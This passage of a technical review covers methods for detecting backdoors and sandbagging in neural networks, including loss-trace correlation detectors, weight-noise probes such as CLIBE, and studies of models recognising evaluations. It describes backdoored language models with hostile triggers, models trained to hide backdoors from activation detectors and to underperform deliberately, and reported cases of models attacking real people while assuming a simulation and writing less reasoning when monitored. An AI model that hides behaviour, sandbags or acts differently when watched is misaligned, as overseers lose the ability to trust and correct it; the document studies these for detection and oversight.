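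It is also unclear how well the model had memorised them. Their initial losses range from 4.9 to 10.1, no lower than those of ordinary stories. If these are averages per token, the highest is close to the 10.8 expected from guessing uniformly among GPT-Neo's roughly 50,000 tokens. This test is therefore weaker evidence than the one with mislabelled digits.

### Which inputs respond together

A high per-input LLC shows that an answer is fragile, but not whether it depends on the same weights as other answers. Comparing loss traces can help determine this, because a random change to weights that two inputs both rely on tends to affect both losses at once.

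Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, collect these comparisons in a table that holds the covariance between the losses of every pair of inputs:

$$K(z,z') = \mathrm{Cov}_w\big[\ell(z;w),\,\ell(z';w)\big].$$

If two mechanisms use separate weights and the loss is the sum of one term for each mechanism, the localised posterior is a product of two distributions. The two sets of weights then vary independently, so the covariance between the two mechanisms' losses is zero. In the two-block example, the losses on an ordinary and a rare input have a correlation of 0, while the losses on two ordinary inputs have a correlation of 1. These correlations are the same even when the estimation data contain no rare inputs.

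Adam and colleagues tested the prediction on a two-layer transformer that adds and divides numbers modulo 97, with a separate vocabulary for each operation. Across 10,000 inputs, covariances between the two tasks were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger. Division problems with a dividend of zero formed their own small cluster, which makes sense because the answer is always zero. Adam and colleagues don't know whether the transformer uses separate weights for the two tasks, so the result is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm every step.

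A larger test compared 10,000 photographs using an image classifier. Photographs of related things tended to have correlated losses, and the overall pattern resembled a standard hierarchy of word meanings, with a clear split between animals and objects. The paper suggests using the method to detect anomalies, but cautions that it shows correlation rather than causation and that the results depend on the localisation strength $\gamma$.

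The same covariance, with its sign reversed, estimates how training on one example affects the loss on another. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) use it in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* to avoid inverting the Hessian, which is impossible when some directions have zero curvature. They checked the predictions by retraining image classifiers on many random subsets of CIFAR-10 and measuring the losses. The predictions were about as accurate as those of the best existing method. For a language model with 14 million weights, the predictions were less accurate than that method's, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling. They add that the best sampler settings are not yet well understood, particularly for language models.

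### A detector built on a trusted set

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, turn these comparisons into a test for hidden behaviour. The test is meant to flag an output that comes from an unusual internal mechanism, even if the output looks normal. They assume that the user has the trained weights and a trusted set of inputs, but doesn't know how the network was trained or what any trigger looks like.

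The method works as follows:

1. Divide the trusted inputs into two groups. One supplies the gradients for SGLD, and the other serves as a reference.
2. Label each reference input and each new input with the answer that the unperturbed network gives.
3. Run SGLD from the trained weights and record the loss on all of these inputs at every step.
4. Calculate the correlation between the loss trace of each new input and every reference trace.
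5. Combine the correlations into one score. A low score means that the trusted inputs don't explain the network's answer.

The simplest score is the mean correlation. For images, Lyons Keenan and colleagues also average the correlations within each class and take the highest average, because a clean photograph of a dog need only resemble other photographs of dogs. A third score replaces ordinary correlation with a measure that also penalises differences in the mean and variance of the traces. This helps because the loss tends to rise more on triggered inputs than on clean ones, as it does for rare inputs in the two-block example.

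### Why hidden behaviour might lie in flat directions

A calculation for small changes to the weights shows when the correlation should be low. Let $g$ and $g'$ be the gradients of the loss on two inputs, and let $\kappa_i$ be the eigenvalues of the Hessian on the trusted data. If the localised posterior is roughly a bell curve, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big[\ell,\ell'\big] \approx \sum_i \frac{g_i\,g'_i}{n\beta\kappa_i + \gamma},$$

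where $g_i$ is the component of $g$ along the $i$-th eigenvector. The covariance vanishes if the two gradients have no directions in common.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that clean and triggered inputs should differ in this way because a backdoor that leaves clean performance intact should lie mostly in flat directions of the trusted Hessian. Moving the weights along a sharp direction changes the loss on trusted inputs, so a backdoor that relied on sharp directions would reduce the network's accuracy on clean data, and ordinary testing would probably catch it. They treat this argument as geometric intuition, because the bell-curve approximation isn't strictly valid for real networks.

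They checked the argument on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute the full Hessian. They trained it on clean digits and then added a backdoor, so they could also examine the resulting weight change. The classifier was right on 93.5% of clean digits, and the backdoor worked on 97.6% of triggered ones. They ranked the eigenvectors of the trusted Hessian from sharpest to flattest and counted how many it took to capture 90% of the gradient's squared length. It took 208 for clean inputs and 1,605 for triggered inputs. The weight change that installed the backdoor also lay mainly in flatter directions.

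These directions are flat only by comparison, since the 1,605 eigenvectors are the sharpest 13% of the total. If the triggered gradients had been spread evenly over all directions, capturing 90% would have taken about 11,250 eigenvectors. The trusted data may therefore constrain some of the weights that the backdoor uses, but probably only weakly, because the 127 sharpest directions account for 90% of the total curvature. The remaining directions have, on average, about 900 times less curvature than those 127.

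Lyons Keenan and colleagues also derive the condition $R^2A > 1$ for successful detection. $R$ measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with clean gradients than with triggered ones, and $A$ measures how much more freely the walk moves along triggered gradients than along clean ones. For the digit classifier, $R^2A$ was 1.15, just above the threshold. However, the derivation assumes that the components of all gradients point the same way, which makes triggered inputs look more like trusted ones than they usually are.

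Curvature may matter less in the larger experiments than this account suggests. The image experiments use $n\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 10{,}000$, so the trusted data constrain the weights more strongly than the pull towards their trained values only in directions where the curvature exceeds 100. For the language models, with $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 50{,}000$, the threshold is 5,000. In most directions, the denominator in the formula is then close to $\gamma$, and the correlation is close to the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. This is only a rough guide, because the experiments use adaptive step sizes. With these settings, the data used to run SGLD have little effect on which weights it visits, and the result depends mainly on which inputs the researcher compares.

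### Results on image classifiers

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method on networks from BackdoorBench, using 25 combinations of attack and dataset. They report a defence effectiveness rating, which goes up when the defence lowers the attack's success rate and down when it lowers accuracy on clean images. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

When attackers had poisoned 5% of the training data, the best score that judges each input separately had an average rating of 0.93, which means that the attack's success rate fell by about 86 percentage points more than clean accuracy did. The best of seven competing defences, which blends other images into the input and measures how stable the network's answer is, averaged 0.83. If the user can compare many new inputs with each other as well as with the trusted set, the average rises from 0.93 to 0.97, partly because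 triggered inputs resemble one another.

These ratings are somewhat optimistic for all the detectors that judge individual inputs, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest rating. In practice, a user wouldn't know that threshold. The best way of combining correlations also varied. On one attack against Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the mean correlation scored 0.50, no better than doing nothing, while the score that includes mean and variance reached 0.77.

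With only 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the best rating fell to 0.63, against 0.59 for the best competitor. Part of this fall comes from how the rating is defined. Even a perfect defence can't score above $(1+s)/2$, where $s$ is the attack's success rate without any defence, and Wu and colleagues found that $s$ is usually lower when fewer images are poisoned. The poisoning rate also differs from the share $e$ in the two-block example. It measures how often the network saw the trigger during training, whereas the trusted set contains no triggered images at any poisoning rate.

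### Results on language models

Lyons Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) to give a fixed hostile reply when a trigger appears. In the simplest version, the trigger is a tag in the prompt. In a harder version, the prompt includes a short biography of the user, and the model gives the hostile reply only to software engineers. They repeated the simplest version with Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights).

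Another version of Gemma was fine-tuned to hide its backdoor. An extra term in the loss penalised the model whenever a detector flagged its activations on triggered inputs as unusual. The detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far activations lie from their typical values relative to how much they normally vary.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The first four detectors use activations.

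| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Loss traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Llama, tag | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, user's job | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, trained to hide | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

Extra training to hide the backdoor from one activation detector weakened the others too, though one activation detector, TED, still reached 0.91. The training had no visible effect on the loss traces.

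The test counts only triggered inputs that produced the hostile reply and clean inputs that didn't, so anyone who read the replies could separate the two groups. This makes the task easier in one respect, and a test with less obvious outputs is more informative. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a model that judges whether sums are correct by a rule that depends on a name in the prompt. For "Alice" it uses ordinary addition, and for "Bob" it adds one to the first digit of the right answer. Either way, it answers only "True" or "False". With a trusted set containing only Alice's sums, the version of the method that compares many inputs at once separated Bob's sums perfectly.

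The method also responds to unusual inputs that involve no backdoor. On an ordinary image classifier, it detected images subtly altered to cause mistakes, with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.98. It was also fairly good at identifying photographs from unfamiliar datasets, though specialised methods were sometimes better. A low score therefore shows that the network processes an input differently from trusted inputs, which can happen for innocent reasons.

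### How clean the trusted set must be

The trusted set must contain inputs on which the network uses its normal mechanisms, and correct outputs alone don't guarantee this. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested what happens when triggered images get into the reference group by mistake. They used a CIFAR-10 classifier and measured the AUROC for each way of combining the correlations.

| Reference group | Mean correlation | Best class | Best class, with mean and variance |
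|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 2% with the same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |

Images with a different trigger had little effect on detection, because they don't help to explain the backdoor under test. Images with the same trigger reduced detection gradually, and the best-class score was affected most, probably because the network assigns all triggered images to the same class. If 125 of 2,500 reference images contain the trigger, they make up about a third of that class, and a new triggered image can match it well.

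The reference group can be small. With only 50 images, the best-class score still reached 0.988. Computing time is a greater obstacle, because the method has to evaluate every input at each step of the walk. Processing one input took about 12 seconds for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama on a powerful graphics processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest selecting suspicious inputs with activation detectors, then examining those inputs more closely with loss traces. Any input that the activation detectors missed would then never reach the slower test, so the user would have to set a low threshold for suspicion.

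The method also needs a triggering input, or something close to one, because drift in the backdoor's weights shows up only in the loss on inputs that use them. Such an input is easier to find when monitoring a deployed model than when testing it in advance, since the trigger will be among the inputs if anyone uses it.

Prompts that only resemble a backdoor's trigger may sometimes be enough to reveal it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a different detector, for language models, on a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of ten test prompts, those about Harry Potter in general and those about obsession with a fictional franchise both stood out sharply, although neither was the exact trigger. Whether loss traces respond in the same way to prompts that resemble the trigger is an open question.

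### Training a network against the score

The backdoor in Gemma was hidden only from activation detectors. Lyons Keenan and colleagues don't report training a network to evade their own score, and no published experiment appears to have done so. The AUROC of 1.00 shows that hiding the backdoor from an activation detector didn't also hide it from loss traces, but not how well the method would work against an attacker who knew about it.

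*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports the closest available result. When the researchers added a term to the training loss that penalised detection, the model had difficulty learning the backdoor at all. They infer that their detector's anomaly score is closely tied to the backdoor itself. If the same were true of loss traces, a model would have to give up the hidden behaviour to evade detection.

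Evasion may be difficult because the correlation is high only if the network's losses on triggered and trusted inputs rise and fall together across many nearby weight settings. Changing the network's answers or activations at the trained weights isn't enough. But a network could meet this requirement if its backdoor were built from mechanisms that ordinary inputs already use.

Some backdoors seem to work partly by reusing components that the model already has. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies language models with harmless backdoors that make them continue an English prompt in another language. The triggers activate the models' existing language components rather than an isolated circuit, although the models also need features that recognise the trigger.

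The two-block example roughly shows how much sharing would be needed. Suppose the rare behaviour uses 20 directions and ordinary inputs use 100. The table shows the correlation between the loss on a rare input and the loss on an ordinary one.

| Directions shared | Weak pull ($n\beta = 1000$, $\gamma = 10$) | Strong pull ($n\beta = 100$, $\gamma = 10{,}000$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 of 20 | 0.007 | 0.33 |
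| 20 of 20 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With a weak pull, the five directions that ordinary inputs don't use drift so far that they dominate the loss on the rare input, so the correlation stays near zero unless the sharing is almost complete. With a strong pull, all the directions move by similar amounts, and partial sharing is enough to raise the correlation. In a real network, where clean inputs are far from perfectly correlated, a value of 0.33 might look normal.

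This suggests repeating the test with a weaker pull, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that their method performed best when $\gamma$ was above 1,000. This may be because a weaker pull lets the walk damage too many mechanisms at once, including those that clean inputs also use.

### Differences from a model that recognises tests

Lyons Keenan and colleagues use backdoors because researchers can't readily obtain models that reason deceptively. A model with a planted backdoor resembles one that recognises tests in that both behave differently depending on a feature of the input. But the backdoors in these experiments mostly link a specific cue to a fixed response, and the models learn them from examples chosen for that purpose. A model that came to recognise tests without such training would probably rely on general abilities that it also needs for other tasks. Test recognition would then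 share more of its directions with those tasks, which would make it harder to detect.

With a backdoor, trusted inputs represent normal behaviour and the trigger is rare. But if the trusted inputs come from tests that a model recognises, they represent its behaviour under observation. Inputs from ordinary use would then get the low scores, provided the model handles them through different weights. Test questions and real requests usually differ anyway, so, as with LLCs, a researcher would need a comparable model that doesn't recognise the tests to tell whether the low scores came from test recognition.

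## Experiments that add noise to the weights

Loss traces can reveal a backdoor only if the researcher has an input that activates it. A researcher with only clean inputs could instead add noise to the weights, which might activate the backdoor without its trigger. If that works, the choice of data hides less than the theory suggests, because clean inputs that reveal nothing at the trained weights may reveal something at nearby weights.

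### Activating a backdoor on clean images

The idea has a history in image classifiers. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, searched for the small change to a network that does the most damage on clean images. For each neuron $k$, they multiply the incoming weights by $1+\delta_k$ and the bias, a constant that the neuron adds to its input, by $1+\xi_k$. They then solve

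$$\max_{|\delta_k|,\,|\xi_k|\,\le\,\rho} L(\delta, \xi),$$

where $L$ is the loss on clean images and the budget $\rho$ limits the size of each change.

They compared three 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10: a benign one, one with a fixed trigger and one whose trigger varies from image to image. At the same budget, the backdoored networks always made more errors than the benign one. They assigned most of the misclassified images to the backdoor's target class, although no image contained a trigger. The benign network's errors tended towards a different class.

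This happens because neurons serving the backdoor are almost silent on clean images, but a large enough change to their weights makes them fire. For example, a ReLU neuron, which passes on only positive values, might have a weighted input of 3 and a bias of −4 on a clean image. The total is −1, so the neuron stays silent. Changing both by 10% in the direction that favours firing gives 3.3 − 3.6 = −0.3, which is still negative. Changing both by 40% gives 4.2 − 2.4 = 1.8, and the neuron fires. At the trained weights, this neuron contributes nothing to the curvature on that image, however much harm it does once it fires.

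The two-block example is too pessimistic here because its block B never affects the output on ordinary inputs, no matter how far the weights move. In a real network, the backdoor's neurons also receive signals from ordinary images, and they stay inactive only because those signals are too weak.

Wu and Wang used the effect to repair networks. Using only 500 clean images, they searched for neurons whose removal keeps the clean loss low even under the worst perturbation. Across six attacks, the average success rate of the backdoor fell from 97.6% to 1.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.5 points. Without the perturbations, the search found no neurons to remove and the backdoor kept working. The images were the same in both cases, so the information about the backdoor came from perturbing the weights.

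The result depends on both the number of search steps and the perturbation budget. Against one attack, with a budget of 0.1, the backdoor still worked 65% of the time after one step and 0.9% after ten. But with a budget of 0.4, it worked 0.5% of the time after one step and 31% after ten. Wu and Wang attribute this to large perturbations making many normal neurons look suspicious too. A researcher who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists would have trouble choosing between these settings.

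### Searching for a hidden label in language classifiers

A similar search works on language models that classify text. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looked for backdoors triggered by a writing style, a sentence structure or a passage continued by a language model. These triggers have no fixed word, so a researcher can't easily guess them.

For each pair of labels, CLIBE changes the weights of one attention layer until the model gives the wrong label to a small set of ordinary texts, at most 80. It then applies the same change to other texts with the same original label. In a backdoored model, these texts also tend to get the wrong label, with similar confidence. In a benign model, the results are more scattered. CLIBE measures the scatter and flags the model if the scatter is below a fixed threshold.

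Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on 1,080 backdoored and 960 benign models. In an ablation on news classifiers, CLIBE with the perturbation detected between 85% and 97.5% of the backdoored BERT models, depending on the trigger. When the researchers calculated the same statistic at the trained weights instead, it detected between 2.5% and 7.5%, no better than its false alarm rate.

CLIBE also detected backdoors planted by attackers who knew about the method. No one seems to have tested loss traces this way. In one version of the test, the attacker planted the backdoor without changing the layer that CLIBE perturbs, and CLIBE still caught 97% of these models. It caught only 58% of models with backdoors that respond to a particular sentence structure and affect only one class of text. CLIBE also flagged three of 49 popular models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. One of them, a toxicity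 classifier with over 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96% of texts containing one of the suspected triggers.

A theorem in the same paper suggests why such small changes can be enough. It concerns a simplified classifier and assumes that the two classes are far apart. If the trigger is small compared with the signal that separates the classes, some proportionally small change to the weights makes the backdoored classifier confidently give clean inputs the attacker's label. No change of that size does this to a benign classifier. If the trigger is one-tenth the size of the signal, the required weight change is at most about 14%. A network that reacts strongly to a faint trigger has to amplify it, which also makes the network sensitive to changes in its weights.

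### Why one method finds steepness and the other flatness

Zeng and colleagues also report that backdoored models have smaller Hessian eigenvalues than benign ones. This seems to contradict Wu and Wang, who found backdoored networks more sensitive. But Zeng and colleagues computed their Hessians at the perturbed weights, after CLIBE's search had pushed each model towards the wrong label, whereas Wu and Wang measured how many errors a network makes within a given distance of its trained weights.

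The results are consistent with each other if a backdoored network's trained weights lie near a broad region of weight space where the network gives almost every input the attacker's label. The loss on clean inputs would then rise steeply toward that region, as Wu and Wang found, and level off inside it, as Zeng and colleagues found. The sigmoid switch in the theory section has this shape, flat at the trained weights, steep in the middle and flat again on the far side. Neither result describes the Hessian at the trained weights. BackdoorBench found that Hessian to be fairly small on clean images for most backdoored networks. A low eigenvalue is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where in weight space it was measured.

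### Random noise and deliberate underperformance

Both searches need a target behaviour. Wu and Wang's method pushes the model towards errors, and CLIBE pushes it towards a particular label. Zeng and colleagues extended CLIBE to models that write text, but they had to assume that the hidden behaviour was toxic writing and train a classifier to recognise it. Someone who suspects that a model behaves differently in tests may not be able to describe the hidden behaviour, but they can still add random noise, which doesn't require a description.

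So far, these experiments have mainly been used to detect sandbagging. In 2024, Tice and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to the weights of a sandbagging model sometimes raised its score, whereas benign models tended to get worse. The noise may disrupt whatever holds the score down before it disrupts the ability itself.

A small replication, *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, tested a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 350 school mathematics problems, using a prompt that told it to underperform. The experimenter tried ten random noise patterns at five strengths, and for some patterns the score recovered. Sometimes a pattern made the model worse at low strength but better at higher strength, so the effect of small noise doesn't always predict the effect of large noise.

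The model usually underperformed by skipping the working and guessing. Its score under noise depended strongly on how often it did this, so the noise probably helped mainly by making the model show its working again. The model did recover real ability, but this shows only that noise can stop a model from following an instruction in its prompt.

Underperformance that comes from training is harder to disturb. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. The researchers tried weight noise only after the exercise, when they knew which models had been trained to underperform. They used two models, Cedar and Oak, both based on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Each underperforms on certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password,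 so the researchers could measure its true ability by including the password.

The improvement ratio measures the effect of the noise by dividing the highest accuracy across all noise levels and random seeds by the average accuracy without noise. The noise was low-rank, so it changed each weight matrix in only a few random directions.

| Condition | Typical improvement ratio |
|---|---|
| Models prompted to underperform | about 2 |
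| Cedar and Oak, on tasks where they underperform | 1.094 |
| Cedar and Oak, where they perform well | 1.038 |

The difference between the last two rows is statistically significant ($p = 0.018$), but the ratios within each group varied by more than that difference. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the method is unreliable and would have been difficult to calibrate. (The paper is also inconsistent about which tasks Oak underperforms on. The main text names only a set of hacking challenges, while an appendix includes tic-tac-toe.)

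Some results were better than the low average. The ratio for Cedar reached 1.25 on a set of reasoning tasks and a set of graduate-level science questions. The password raises Cedar's accuracy from 75% to 90% on the reasoning tasks and from 37% to 45% on the science questions, which are ratios of about 1.2. The best noise setting therefore recovered about as much accuracy as the password did on these tasks, although part of that may be luck.

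Luck can raise the ratio because it is calculated from the best of many attempts. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and noise changes which answers it gets right without making it any better. The best of 20 runs will then score about 59% on average, which gives a ratio of almost 1.2. Choosing the best noise on one set of questions and measuring the improvement on another avoids this problem.

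Taylor and colleagues also compared the ratio with how far each model had fallen below the original Llama on the same task, and found a correlation of 0.74. The trend was similar with and without the password. Oak improved under noise even on tasks where its makers hadn't meant it to underperform. Adding noise therefore seems to reveal that a model could do better, whether it underperforms because of a deliberate strategy or clumsy training.

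Adding noise to the activations has done no better on behaviour that comes from training. In the post *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, activation noise clearly helped when a prompt told a model to answer arithmetic questions like a toddler, at least when the model didn't show its working. On a model trained to underperform without a password, the noise gave no improvement when the model always chose its most likely next token. When the model sampled its answers, the best of 100 noise patterns gave only a small improvement. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that activation noise didn't significantly help an auditor discover secrets that models had been trained to keep.

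### Noise also improves ordinary models

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) found that noise often helps a model that is already doing its best, whereas the sandbagging test assumes that it rarely does. Gan and Isola added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to the weights of Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. A greater share of the random changes improved accuracy in larger models. Changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others.

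The gains can be far larger than those in the sandbagging experiments. When Gan and Isola kept the best noisy copies of a Llama model with 8 billion weights and took a vote among their answers, accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 10.8% to 63.6%. They attribute part of the improvement in such experiments to better-formatted answers. No one had trained these models to hide anything, so a higher score under noise is weak evidence of sandbagging, and that evidence gets weaker as models grow.

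The gains may not require changing the weights. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains, then left the network unchanged and added a fixed random number to the score of each possible next token. As before, they selected the best versions and let them vote. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised a model's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when they added noise to all the weights. They argue that noise makes the answers more varied, and that selection and voting then produce most of the gain.

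Sandbagging tests could therefore also add noise to the token scores, as a control. If only the weight noise improves performance, the cause is probably something inside the network. If both improve it, the result is ambiguous. The Qwen model in the small replication underperformed by starting with its final answer, and a random penalty on the token that opens this answer could have prevented this without affecting any hidden mechanism.

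*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) suggests when random noise can work. The researchers sampled 300 random changes to each of 18 models, kept the best 20 and tested them on new questions. On school mathematics problems, only 20% of the selected changes still helped on average. Noise found improvements more often when the region of weights that produce the desired behaviour was wide. For the three behaviours with the narrowest regions, it found none in any model. By the same reasoning, random noise should expose a hidden mechanism only if a wide range of changes to the weights disables it.

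### Which disturbance suits which mechanism

SGLD also moves the weights at random, but it avoids places where the loss on the estimation data is high.

| Disturbance | Size | Direction | Moves that raise the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (Gan and Isola) | 0.005 per weight | Random | No effect on the choice |
| Neuron perturbation (Wu and Wang) | Up to 40% of each neuron's weights and bias | Towards errors on clean data | Favoured |
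| CLIBE (Zeng and colleagues) | Limited relative to one layer's weights | Towards a suspected label | Favoured if they produce that label |
| SGLD | About $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$ per weight in flat directions | Random, with a pull downhill | Penalised |

The size of the perturbation alone doesn't distinguish SGLD from plain noise. The loss-trace experiments on language models used $\gamma = 50{,}000$, which limits each weight's standard deviation to about 0.0045, almost the same as in Gan and Isola's noise. With the $\gamma = 300$ that Chen and Murfet report for Pythia, the limit is about 0.058, although a short SGLD run may not reach it.

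The direction of the weight change matters much more. Suppose a mechanism changes its behaviour only when the weights move a distance $t$ along one particular direction. A search that finds this direction needs to move the weights only by $t$. Random noise needs a total length of about $t\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights, to typically move them that far in this direction. In a network with 11 million weights, this is about 3,300 times as long, and the noise also disturbs the rest of the network. Random noise can compete with a search only when many directions would change the mechanism's behaviour.

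An aimed search is therefore the best choice for finding a backdoor using clean data. Setting off the backdoor raises the loss on clean inputs, so Wu and Wang's method moves toward weights that set it off, while SGLD moves away from them. The two ablations support this, since the same data revealed almost nothing without the search. However, they don't include SGLD or random noise, and none of these experiments compares all three methods on the same network.

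SGLD's bias towards low-loss weights helps the researcher when a model is sandbagging, because disabling the sandbagging mechanism lowers the loss on the test questions. At $n\beta = 1000$, lowering the loss by 0.05 makes a setting of the weights $e^{50}$ times as probable, ignoring the pull towards the trained weights. At $n\beta = 10$, the value used in the loss-trace experiments on language models, the factor is only about 1.6. SGLD with a large enough $n\beta$ should therefore disturb sandbagging more reliably than random noise does, but this is a prediction from the theory, and the experiments on sandbagging models used noise without SGLD.

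The hardest case is a model that switches mechanisms on a test without changing its answers. The loss then can't guide an aimed search toward the switch or make SGLD favor either mechanism. Random noise might change which mechanism the model uses, but the score wouldn't show it. A researcher would have to compare the model's internal activations, or its losses on other inputs, before and after disturbing the weights.

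A model may also be able to recognise strong noise. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) asked models whether someone had disturbed their processing of a sentence. No model said yes more than 12.6% of the time when there was no disturbance, but most said yes at least 95.9% of the time at the highest noise level. The experiment added noise to the activations and asked about it directly, so it doesn't show that a model would notice a change to its weights or behave differently because of one. But the noise levels most likely to break a robust mechanism would probably also be the easiest to notice.

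## Observations of models recognising the data they are given

A model can distort a loss-landscape estimate only if it recognises the data used for the measurement. The newest language models recognise many of the tests researchers give them. Most of the evidence for this comes from conversations and tasks, but many loss-landscape measurements use plain text.

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. A model can say that it may be in a test, represent this internally without saying so, or act differently because of it. It can do any one of these without the others. The model generates no text during an LLC estimate, so whether it would say it is being tested doesn't affect the result. Internal recognition can change the estimate only if it affects the model's outputs, either at the current weights or after a small change to them.

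### What models say

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), by AISI researchers, concludes that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an evaluation of its alignment (whether it reliably pursues the goals its developers intended) in 96% of runs. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

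The model may have considered the possibility that it was being tested without believing it, and the 96% figure covers only tests. If the model raised the same possibility in 90% of real requests, its suspicion would hardly help it distinguish tests from real requests.

Models sometimes mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, the earlier model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. What a model writes about being in a test therefore doesn't reliably show what it would say if asked, let alone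 whether it is in a test.

In Anthropic's own tests too, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Such figures depend heavily on the test, so they can't simply be read as a trend. Fortune (2025) gave a rate of about 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an automated assessment. For the same model, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate that rose to 80% by the end of training.

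Models may also recognise a test without saying so, so counting their remarks about tests will tend to miss some recognition. Li and colleagues note that models without a written reasoning stage mention tests less than 1% of the time, yet don't obviously behave as though they were unaware. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told they were being monitored, as 凤凰网科技 also reports.

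### Asking models to identify tests

A more direct approach is to show a model a transcript and ask where it came from. In 2025, Needham and colleagues built a benchmark for this using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and tested nine leading models on it. Li and colleagues report that the best results were an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model works through a task using tools. The AUROC measures how reliably a model rates test transcripts as more test-like than real ones, and guessing gives 0.5.

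Li and colleagues built a newer version of the benchmark with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answers up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether its purpose is to get something done or to measure performance. The transcript's score is the share of answers that indicate a test. Needham and colleagues had picked five questions that suited GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues picked questions separately for each model, because the fixed set lowered some models' AUROC by as much as 0.08.

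Across 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested scored highest in each of the three commercial families, and all three companies have released newer models since.

Random guessing may be too low a baseline. Chat transcripts make up 76% of the tests but 56% of the real use, so a rule that calls every chat a test and every agentic transcript real would reach about 0.60. The models do far better, but some of their success could come from this difference in the mix of transcripts.

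In all of these experiments, researchers ask the model whether it is being tested. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound, since a model that can't identify a test when asked probably won't notice one unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which they didn't test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the ability to identify tests from the tendency to do so unprompted, and examines both.

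### Recognition inside the network

Researchers can look for recognition in the activations instead. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues used a linear probe to detect it in a Llama model with 70 billion weights, and Chaudhary and colleagues found that recognition scales predictably in four families of open-weight models. Li and colleagues cite both results.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic found that in about 29% of transcripts, its model Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the interpretability readings link awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts,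 compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

Those figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post objecting that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection seems right, because a judge who links a representation to a choice is interpreting the evidence, and the model might have made the same choice without that representation.

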